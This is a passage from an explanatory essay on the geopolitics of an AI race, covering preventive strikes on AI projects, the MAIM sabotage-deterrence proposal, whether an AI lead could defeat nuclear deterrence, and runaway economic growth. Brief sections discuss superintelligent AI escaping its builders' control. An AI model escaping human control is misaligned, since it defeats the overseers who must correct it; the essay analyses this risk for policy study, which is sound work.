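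A rival that expected this would have to act while American companies were still building the data centres or training the AI, because once the system was finished the rival would have no means of resisting. If it could still deter the United States at that point, the system would not have given the United States a decisive advantage, and the rival would have had no need to attack.

Attacking the United States could bring the destruction that the rival wants to avoid. Katzke and Futerman reply that the rival might choose a limited attack, using cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, and bet that Washington would not start a full nuclear war in response. It would only have to destroy enough to remove the American lead. China's official promise never to use nuclear weapons first does not cover a conventional strike. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about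 an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war. The game suggests that people who accept the premises find an attack a natural move, but its players did not face real destruction if they miscalculated.

To illustrate how sure a rival would have to be before it attacked, suppose it considers a ruinous war and American domination equally bad and wants only to minimize the chance of either. A strike might start a ruinous war. Even if it didn't, it might fail to stop the project, leaving the rival in as much danger as before.

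| Chance that a strike starts a ruinous war | Chance that it stops the project, if there is no such war | The rival strikes if it puts the danger of waiting above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 16% |
| 20% | 60% | 29% |
| 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 60% | 63% |

In the second row, a rival that sees a 40% danger in waiting would do better to strike, because striking would carry a danger of about 33% (20% from war, plus 13% from a strike that fails). A rival that expected even odds of a ruinous war would hold back unless it was fairly sure it was about to lose its independence.

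If a rival is certain that superintelligence would leave it at America's mercy, it sees the danger of waiting as close to 100% and strikes in every row. Patell and Guest consider this the most challenging case. They think rivals with "significant uncertainties" are more realistic, and reassurance might then keep those rivals' fear below the level at which they would attack.

### Three ways a race might stay peaceful

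Katzke and Futerman say that racing carries a significant risk of great-power war, but not that war is certain. They allow three exceptions, but find none of them very reassuring.

A rival that did not grasp the stakes would have no reason to attack, but America would then have no reason to race either. Advocates of a race also explain the stakes in public. Chinese officials can read Amodei's 2024 essay, which called for "robust military superiority". America can rely even less on China failing to understand the stakes now that Trump and Xi have discussed superintelligence.

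To keep the project secret, the United States would have to hide its electricity use, construction sites, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Katzke and Futerman also see a dilemma in espionage. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps pace and the United States never becomes dominant. If they cannot, China loses its cheapest way of catching up and has more reason to attack. Tight security might also mean moving the work to a few isolated sites, which a rival could destroy more easily.

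A rival that thinks it can win has less reason to risk a war. Katzke and Futerman object that a rival will think this only if the race is very close, with both sides putting nearly all their AI resources into superintelligence and having no time left for safety. A close race also protects the leader only while the result is in doubt. A state that wants dominance has to win eventually, and unless the last step is very sudden, its rival will at some point realise that it is losing.

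Katzke and Futerman name Russia alongside China as a state that might see an American project as a threat to its existence, but they discuss the hope of winning the race only in China's case. Russia has no leading AI laboratory, so it cannot expect to win. It has a huge nuclear arsenal, but it might still leave the risk of attacking to China.

A forum post, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, describes another way to avoid war. Rivals discover a state's secret project but accept token concessions because they underestimate the danger, which gives the project the few months it needs. The post compares this with the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme, where two years passed between a defector's revelations and foreign inspections. The scenario is plausible enough to count against any claim that war is inevitable. However, it requires rivals to seriously misjudge the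 danger at the worst possible time, and a leader could hardly plan on that.

The post's author guesses that the leading project has a two-thirds chance of trying for dominance, and that such an attempt would have only a one-in-four chance of avoiding a catastrophe in which humanity dies out or permanently loses power. In the author's view, most of that danger comes from AI escaping the control of people who rushed to build it. These are one person's estimates, but they show how someone can think peaceful dominance is possible and still consider it far too risky to attempt.

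### Losing control of the AI, or of the government

A state that avoided war would still face two further barriers, one of which is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it becomes more likely and worse if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage. It would be worse because an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army. It would be more likely because the AI would probably have to improve extremely fast to get that far ahead before anyone copied it, perhaps by doing AI research itself. Engineers would then have little time to find out whether methods that controlled one version would work on a far more capable one.

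The other barrier is the concentration of power at home. Americans could lose their own democracy by winning a race meant to protect it from Chinese authoritarianism. The few people who controlled a superintelligence, perhaps company executives, a project leader or security officials, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. A race would add to the danger because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without public debate.

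Governments might race even if they understood these dangers. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. The example leaves out the risk that building will provoke a war. If that risk is above about 11%, and a war would be just as bad, the total danger of building exceeds 20% and the United States should hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

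### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Three months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) started from similar fears in *Superintelligence Strategy* but suggested that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the defence contractor Scale AI at the time.

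On this argument, a rival would have reason to fear an American superintelligence project whether it succeeded or failed. If the United States kept control of the AI, it could dictate terms to everyone else. If it lost control, the AI could threaten people in China as much as people in America. So even if Beijing fully believed that Washington meant no harm, it might attack because it doubted that American engineers could control what they were building.

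Hendrycks and colleagues also expect officials in a race to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative is falling behind. They write that if several powers take this gamble, it amounts to "global Russian roulette". They reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because satellites would detect the site, and rivals would not wait for it to succeed.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to use a range of methods, from mild to severe. A rival would first spy on a project to learn how far it had advanced. It could then covertly sabotage the project, for example by spoiling a training run. If that failed, it might openly attack the project with cyber weapons, and then consider missile strikes on data centres. In the worst case, the conflict could spread to targets unrelated to AI. Much of this falls short of war, and they think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

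The resulting standoff is called MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction), after mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, neither state tries to monopolise superintelligence because the other would disable the project first. The threat of sabotage is more believable than the threat of nuclear war because carrying it out is less likely to be suicidal. It is also less frightening, because a state whose project is sabotaged can repair its data centre and try again, whereas a state that loses a nuclear war loses its cities.

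The two kinds of deterrence also differ in what happens if they fail. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can retaliate with its surviving weapons, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the loser of an AGI race would have no credible way to strike back. MAIM therefore has to work before the race ends. The paper models the race as a decision about when to invest, and finds a "suicide region" in which competitors build and deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off. They prefer a slim chance of surviving as the leader to certain doom as the follower. If governments reason this way, the threat of sabotage may make them build AI faster.

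*Superintelligence Strategy* makes recommendations, but it also claims that MAIM already exists, because states can sabotage a threatening AI project fairly easily and have good reason to. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, shows that governments will secretly sabotage a programme they fear. There is less evidence that the threat of sabotage restrains anyone in AI. American companies have built enormous data centres above ground, where missiles could easily reach them, which is odd if they expect an attack. A defender of MAIM could answer that Beijing has not yet seen any of these projects as a bid for a strategic monopoly. That may be right, but it would mean that the deterrent has not been tested.

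To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear what they would do at each stage, so that neither side mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a war. They want large data centres built far from cities, and inspections that would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. They also want states to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to go on competing in economic and military uses of AI that fall short of a monopoly.

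A government could agree that MAIM exists today but reject the advice that comes with it. If it believed that China would sabotage its project, for example, it might bury its data centres instead of inviting inspectors. Another government might doubt that MAIM exists yet and still want to create it. Critics have questioned whether rivals could detect a project in time or stop it by sabotage.

If MAIM works as its inventors hope, the threat of attack prevents both war and dominance by any state. War becomes likely only if the leading state presses on despite the threat, or if one side misreads the other. Katzke and Futerman suggest that once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be, the prospect of war may be enough to make them keep an agreement.

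### A model of the race, and the Vassal's Wager

In December 2025, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* applied similar reasoning to countries outside the race. The same team wrote this paper and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its members work at the AI company Conjecture and at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence.

The model assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI and that AI comes to do the most important parts of AI research. From then on, the strategic contest depends on how good each state's best AI is at improving AI. The leader's system finds improvements faster, so the leader pulls further ahead and can use its advantage to develop overwhelming weapons. Each superpower therefore races to take the lead.

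If such powerful AI is possible, the race has three likely outcomes. One superpower may dominate the world with no hope of challenge. People may lose control of the AI, which could lead to human extinction. Or a state that is falling behind may attack the leader's programme and start a war between major powers.

In the model, whether the laggard attacks depends on what it knows about the leader's progress. If progress is easy to predict, or the leader fails to hide its work, the laggard will realise that it has one last chance to act. If the leader hides its progress well and nobody can predict the next advance, the laggard may miss that chance. Under the model, one state could therefore dominate without a war, although every other country would then be at its mercy.

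Middle powers have little influence over any of this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by cutting off chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have large nuclear arsenals and could threaten to use them. But AI progress has no clear threshold for launching a strike, and a nuclear threat doesn't allow for gradual escalation. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* therefore calls this kind of deterrence "exceedingly shaky".

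The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the superpower develops advanced AI first, keeps control of it, avoids a war and then chooses to respect its ally's independence. If the ally puts the chances of these at 60%, 70%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, its overall chance of a good result is about 24%. It might still take the wager, since staying neutral would not protect it from the winner.

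The model's predictions are less definite if AI stops improving before it can take over AI research. Weaker AI might still lead to weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence. Middle powers could also lose influence if American or Chinese companies came to run large parts of their economies.

### Which premises the conclusion depends on

The case for a preventive attack depends more on what rival governments believe about AI than on what AI can do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes three expert views. The first, which it calls the dominance doctrine, is that the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority. The second is that people will lose control of AI, and the third is that AI will replace much human work without becoming a superweapon. A Chinese government that expected AI mainly to replace workers would see an American project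 as an economic challenge and would have little reason to bomb it. A government that feared loss of control might attack even if it did not believe any state could dominate.

A rival must also think that attacking is better than its other options, such as stealing the leader's models, buying more chips, or putting more money into its own programme. China has so far responded to the export controls with measures like these. War becomes more attractive only as such measures stop working, so a leader that closed every other route to advanced AI would make an attack more likely.

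None of the three works shows that a bid for dominance must lead to war. Katzke and Futerman argue for a significant risk, Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could prevent the bid, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* includes peaceful domination among its outcomes. But the works do expose a gap in the case for racing, whose supporters cannot assume both that superintelligence would make America able to dominate every other state and that those states would do nothing about it. Rendall and colleagues find this gap in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seemed to expect that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war and then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses, which they consider "a tall order".

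A race could also lead to war without any attack on a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. They add that AI could speed up military decisions and tempt weaker nuclear states to automate the launch of their weapons. A government that feared losing its deterrent in a first strike might act too quickly in a crisis, even if its fear was unfounded.

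### If the lead grows gradually

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a gradual advance would bring dominance, because the technology would spread and rivals would have time to intervene. These two reasons conflict, because rivals have reason to intervene only if the technology does not spread. If it does spread, they can keep up without attacking.

AI may not spread enough to preserve the balance of power. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, modelled competing blocs by how advanced their AI was, how widely they used it, and how much hardware and capital they had. In some conditions the blocs converged, but in others the gap grew until nobody could close it. A bloc could sometimes pull ahead without self-improving AI, by using AI widely and investing the extra income in further progress.

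A slow lead of this kind gives rivals time to attack, but under the bargaining model it also gives the leader time to compensate them. If the leader pulled ahead over fifteen years, its rival might never prefer fighting to waiting another month. The rival could also use those years to build more missiles and hide them better, so the leader might end up richer but still unable to disarm anyone.

Very fast progress could bring dominance before a rival could respond. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* finds that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and act. An unexpected breakthrough could still catch China unprepared, but IAPS would find that surprising because AI has improved fairly steadily so far. The risk of attack is therefore likely to be highest when a takeoff is slow enough for a rival to see what is happening but too fast for it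 to catch up or negotiate. The leader could then slow down to calm its rival, but it would give up some of the lead it needs to dominate.

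## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

The United States could be far ahead of China in AI and still be unable to give it orders, because China could answer an attack by destroying American cities. As long as a rival can retaliate after a nuclear first strike, it can refuse the leader's terms on anything it would risk a nuclear war to protect. Goldstein and Salib conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that whether deterrence survives matters more than who builds AGI first. They argue that the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives, and they expect grave danger if it fails, whoever wins.

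In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that deterrence will survive. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a great power unless another one protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States has failed to make it give them up.

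Fearon compares older conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, in which size and strength decide the result, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about what is at stake. An AI boom that multiplied America's wealth would help it win a contest of strength, but it would not make Americans more willing to risk the destruction of Los Angeles.

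Deterrence protects only what a state would plausibly risk its cities for. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect that a state far ahead in AI could win proxy wars against nuclear rivals as long as it left their homelands alone. Even if China had to give way in a distant conflict, it might still refuse an order to close its AI laboratories if its leaders thought their survival depended on those laboratories.

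### What an attacker would have to destroy

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states together had 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. Some of these were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the rest were in storage.

| State | Usable warheads | Of these, deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
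| China | 620 | 34 |
| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 |
| Israel | 90 | 0 |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 |

China has 132 mobile launchers for missiles that can reach the United States, about 320 silos for another long-range missile, and 72 missiles on submarines. It seems to store most of its warheads apart from the missiles, so a surprise attack in peacetime would be more dangerous to it than one in a crisis, when it would have armed and scattered its launchers. Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar point about nuclear powers in general. In peacetime most of their weapons are at known bases, and an attacker would have to search only for a handful of submarines at sea, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

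Strategists call an attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons a "splendid first strike". Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, five launchers would survive, and the chance that none would survive is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
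|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

To have a 90% chance of destroying all 132 of China's mobile launchers, an attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% against each one. A 95% success rate would give only about a 0.1% chance of destroying them all, before counting any silos or submarines.

Missile defence would make the attacker's task easier. If a strike destroys 95% of the launchers, each surviving launcher fires one missile, and the attacker shoots down 80% of those missiles, then as many get through as after a 99% strike without defences. To match a 99.9% strike, the attacker would have to shoot down 98% of them.

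These figures matter most to a government that will accept no retaliation at all. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. In a March 2026 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit focused on global risks, they described a long dispute about the value of destroying only part of an enemy's arsenal. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be nearly useless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

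If leaders accept the second view, AI could give the United States more bargaining power long before it made a splendid first strike possible. A president who expected to lose two cities would still be very reluctant to attack, but a threat to escalate might be easier to believe. Winter-Levy says technology cannot settle the political question of how much damage is unacceptable.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

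Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and by guiding underwater drones that follow a submarine once it is detected.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) predicts that satellites will do much of the searching for submarines. A moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect in some conditions. Satellites with lasers might also find stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

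A defender could jam the attacker's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Russia and China mostly keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors and ships can protect them. An attacker that missed even one submarine could face severe retaliation, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

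The Cold War shows that this protection can weaken for a time. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. But it never tracked them well enough to destroy them all in a first strike, and the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. American satellites and listening posts probably collect far more data than human analysts can study, and programmers can train AI to recognize Chinese launchers using pictures from military parades. AI could narrow down where each launcher might be, so the attacker would need fewer warheads to cover the area. The defender could hide launchers in tunnels or under netting, build dummy vehicles, and shoot down satellites in a crisis. Many of these measures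 are cheap and need no advanced AI, so even a state far behind could use them.

AI may also help states hide their nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts the fear of disarming strikes with the view of Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, who thinks AI could make military deception much more effective and act as a "fog of war machine". The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine. It expects AI to speed up the contest between hiders and finders, and thinks decisive leads may be brief and hard to recognise at the time.

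Fearon adds two reasons why better intelligence would not be enough. A commander can choose a launcher's next hiding place by tossing a coin, and no AI could predict the result without information it lacks. An attacker also could not rehearse thousands of steps against a real enemy, so it could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

The second argument is strong but incomplete. An attacker could secretly track a submarine for weeks and check its predictions when the submarine returned to port. After years of correct predictions, it would have good reason to trust its sensors. But it still could not test whether it could destroy every launcher at once, or whether the rival had weapons it had never seen. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it, and then risk the country on it.

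Geist goes further and argues that combining so many kinds of sensor data may be impossible even for a superintelligence, because the computation would be too large. Winter-Levy is unsure of this. Proofs of this kind usually show that no method can solve every case efficiently, but an attacker would need only a method that worked on the particular submarines and launchers it faced. The lack of information about hidden weapons is a firmer obstacle than the size of the computation.

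### Missile defence and cheap mass production

A state that could not destroy all of a rival's missiles on the ground might try to shoot down the rest in flight. A missile fired from China or Russia reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound. In that time, the defending state has to detect the launch, tell the warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. AI could predict their paths more accurately and help engineers design lighter interceptors, but the rival can add decoys for much less than the defending state spends on interceptors.

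SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence project. Winter-Levy mentions about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, when it is slow and has not released its decoys, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at that moment. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says more than 1,600 interceptors would be needed to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18.

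Pimpale thinks that AI could change these economics. He expects AI to do most of the design, testing and paperwork for military hardware by the mid-2030s and to cut the hardware's cost about tenfold. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender loses. If the interceptor cost $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would win easily. The same savings would let the leading state build its search satellites, underwater drones and accurate missiles all at once, and a rival without such AI could not afford to keep up.

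The example requires a much larger price cut than the one forecast. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor from $10 million to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. A much richer state might still win at equal prices, but it would have to buy extra interceptors to make up for decoys and for interceptors that are out of position in orbit.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. Pimpale uses the accounts of the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. To reach a tenth, the companies would also have to cut what they spend on building and launching rockets by about 70 to 80%. He argues that components could become much cheaper too. A star tracker,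 which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Savings like this are plausible for such devices, but less so for fuel, metal and launch sites.

A defence project on this scale would also give rivals time to respond. The Trump administration estimated that building Golden Dome would take three years, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous. In that time a rival could build more missiles, weapons that fly lower and change direction, or other kinds of weapon. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack a coast from thousands of miles away, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that it says flew 14,000 kilometres in October 2025. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes Burevestnik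 as partly a hedge against future American defences, and reports that experts see no imminent collapse in Russia's ability to retaliate.

Fearon points out that a desperate state could smuggle a nuclear weapon into its rival's territory in advance. Ukraine recently smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack military airfields. Even with excellent missile defences, a state leading in AI would still have to find every weapon smuggled through its ports or across its borders.

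### Interference with command systems

The calculation for 100 launchers assumed that each one survives or fails independently. Real launchers depend on the same leaders and overlapping communications, so one successful attack on the command system could stop many of them at once. If a cyberattack had a 50% chance of blocking all orders to retaliate, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 0.6% to about 50%, even if it got no better at finding launchers.

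This makes command systems the most worrying target. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most likely way for AI to weaken deterrence, and also the hardest to assess, because outsiders know so little about the networks. Even a temporary failure that stopped a government from sending orders for several hours could help an attacker, who could use that time to hunt for launchers that survived the first wave and would no longer have to destroy them all in the same few minutes.

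Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too. If one kind of decoy fooled its software, dozens of the defender's launchers might survive, and the attacker might discover the mistake only after it had fired its missiles.

Nuclear states have prepared for decades for attacks on their commanders. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some states have built command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy these, so finding them would not help an attacker much. Fearon recommends isolating the most important computers from outside networks and using random codes printed on paper. An attacker that broke in would also find it hard to test its software without revealing itself.

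Some procedures allow retaliation even after a country's leadership has been killed. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to allow retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, and Russia reportedly still maintains it. These arrangements make a cyberattack less useful, because missiles may launch without a new order.

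States can also launch before the enemy's warheads arrive, a policy known as launch on warning. China appears to be moving towards it. Kristensen and Korda cite a Pentagon report that China's satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Pimpale notes that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. If the alert came as quickly, China would have about six minutes to decide and fire. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over such a warning system, but thinks AI that is good at finding software flaws might confuse or delay it.

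### How large and how fast the lead would have to be

Most of these defences take time, so they may fail if the leader's AI improves much faster than its rivals can respond. Winter-Levy says the result depends on whether the leader turns AI into military power faster than other states adapt. If it does, their weapons could be unusually vulnerable at times. Other governments could see the leader spreading sensors across the sea or filling orbit with interceptors, as it would have to do. But they might not notice if AI suddenly became much better at analysing data that American satellites already collect.

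Even then, the leading state would have to trust the new system and prepare its forces to use it. Armed forces seldom adopt technology as quickly as engineers invent it, and the high stakes would give them reason to be careful. Political and moral concerns might also restrain the leading state, as they did the United States when it declined to use its atomic monopoly against the Soviet Union.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* agrees that a first strike would be too uncertain to justify on its own, but is more pessimistic about what happens later. It argues that nuclear weapons protect a state only temporarily. A state with advanced AI can use that time to protect its forces in new ways, while a state without it will eventually fall too far behind. On this view, the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry. Russia would be more vulnerable despite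 having far more warheads than China, because it has almost no ability to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier still to disarm or pressure.

The leader might prevail without attacking. It could make a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war, while its economy and armed forces grew. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares this with the Soviet collapse, which the cost of an arms race helped cause. The collapse is evidence that a nuclear state can fall apart without being invaded. It is weaker evidence that the leader could then dictate terms, because Russia kept its weapons and still defies the United States. North Korea has also resisted for decades, though the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output. The leader also could not be sure which demand would provoke a nuclear war.

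If nuclear deterrence will depend more and more on AI, a state that gave up advanced AI would also give up its future security. China would then have another reason to refuse a takeover of its AI development, even if it trusted the United States not to exploit its lead immediately.

For the next few years, the evidence favours Fearon, as well as Winter-Levy and Lalwani, at least for China and Russia. A three-month lead in AI models is short compared with the years it takes to build satellites, interceptors and underwater drones. Pimpale's argument assumes a much larger lead. He dates it to the mid-2030s, but it could come sooner, since AI had already begun to speed up its own development by September 2026. Nobody can confidently predict what a superintelligence might invent after that. Fearon objects that people can always win the argument if they may imagine any ability at all. His objection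 shows that such fears are hard to test, but some of them could still be correct.

### When a state only fears for its deterrent

A rival may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if no such strike is possible, as Karl Mueller argues in the same volume as Fearon's essay. A frightened government might attack the AI project. It might also change how it handles its nuclear weapons, which could cause a war nobody planned.

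A government that feared a rival's AI could send its launchers out of their bases and drive them faster, which makes accidents more likely. It could also let lower-ranking officers order a launch in case its leaders were killed or cut off. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, notes that a state worried about its command system may reduce the number of steps before a counterattack. Each measure makes retaliation more certain but also makes a launch by mistake more likely. If these measures created a 1% chance of an accidental nuclear launch each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be about 18%, even if the feared AI never worked.

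Rivals could also misread defensive steps. Russia might launch Burevestnik missiles early in a crisis so that they would already be in the air if an attack came, and the United States might mistake the launches for the start of a Russian attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if disarming strikes seem more feasible, nuclear powers will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

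Some of the conditions for such a mistake already exist. SIPRI estimates that states keep 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In 2022 North Korea said it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let AI decide on a launch, but that AI could still push people towards war through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of events.

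Uncertainty can also restrain the leader. According to the Modern War Institute, a state that cannot tell real launchers from decoys has less reason to strike first. But its rival cannot see those doubts and may prepare for an attack that the leader would never risk. Lalwani therefore advises officials to be careful when talking about a race to build a wonder weapon, because such talk could make nuclear competition more dangerous before such a weapon exists.

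## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A state might also try to dominate without threatening anyone's nuclear weapons, by growing until every other economy was tiny compared with its own. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined this route in August 2025. The leading country would spend its income on more AI and robots, which would generate more income to reinvest. Davidson calls the analysis speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

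### How a modest lead could become a huge one

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative size doesn't change, so a country that produces 60% of their combined output today will still produce 60% in a century.

AGI combined with capable robots could end this pattern. A country that gets richer today can build more factories, but it can't quickly produce more adults to work in them. If robots did the work, the country could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output and build still more workers. The growth rate would keep rising, which is called superexponential growth. Davidson illustrates it with this equation:

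Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

If k is 0.0005 and two economies start at 60 and 40, the larger one initially grows at 3% a year and the smaller one at 2%.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
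|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller country nearly triples its output but ends up with 2% of the total. This result assumes that the two countries do not trade or copy each other's technology.

The equation cannot hold for long, because it makes the larger economy infinite after 33 years and four months. But one country could widen its lead with much slower growth than that. At 3% growth, a country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead on the same path. If output later doubled every two years, Davidson calculates, that 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings, and the leader's output would be 128 times its rival's.

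Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts. At the low end, a scenario based on the economist Daron Acemoglu's work raises world growth from 2.07% to 2.19% a year. Output would then double every 32 years, and no country would outgrow the rest of the world. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of 30% a year or more is possible by the end of the decade, which would double output in under three years.

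*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI should speed up growth by adding to research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does as much research as people, their combined effort should grow at close to AI's pace, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in a decade. Progress would be slower in fields that need long or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

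Factories also take time to build. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), the researcher Damon Binder estimates that an economy's output could double roughly every year if labour were free. He bases this on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. A reader objected that the estimate shows such growth is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, since the tables cannot show whether governments would allow so much construction or whether anyone would pay for it.

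### Trade, and the need for other countries' goods

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would form an economy three times its size and outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

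Davidson thinks the United States might outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. American output is now about a third of everyone else's, and if it grew eightfold relative to theirs, the United States would have about 72% of the total. By the same calculation, China would have two thirds. But the comparison with Britain is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and still left it with only 8%.

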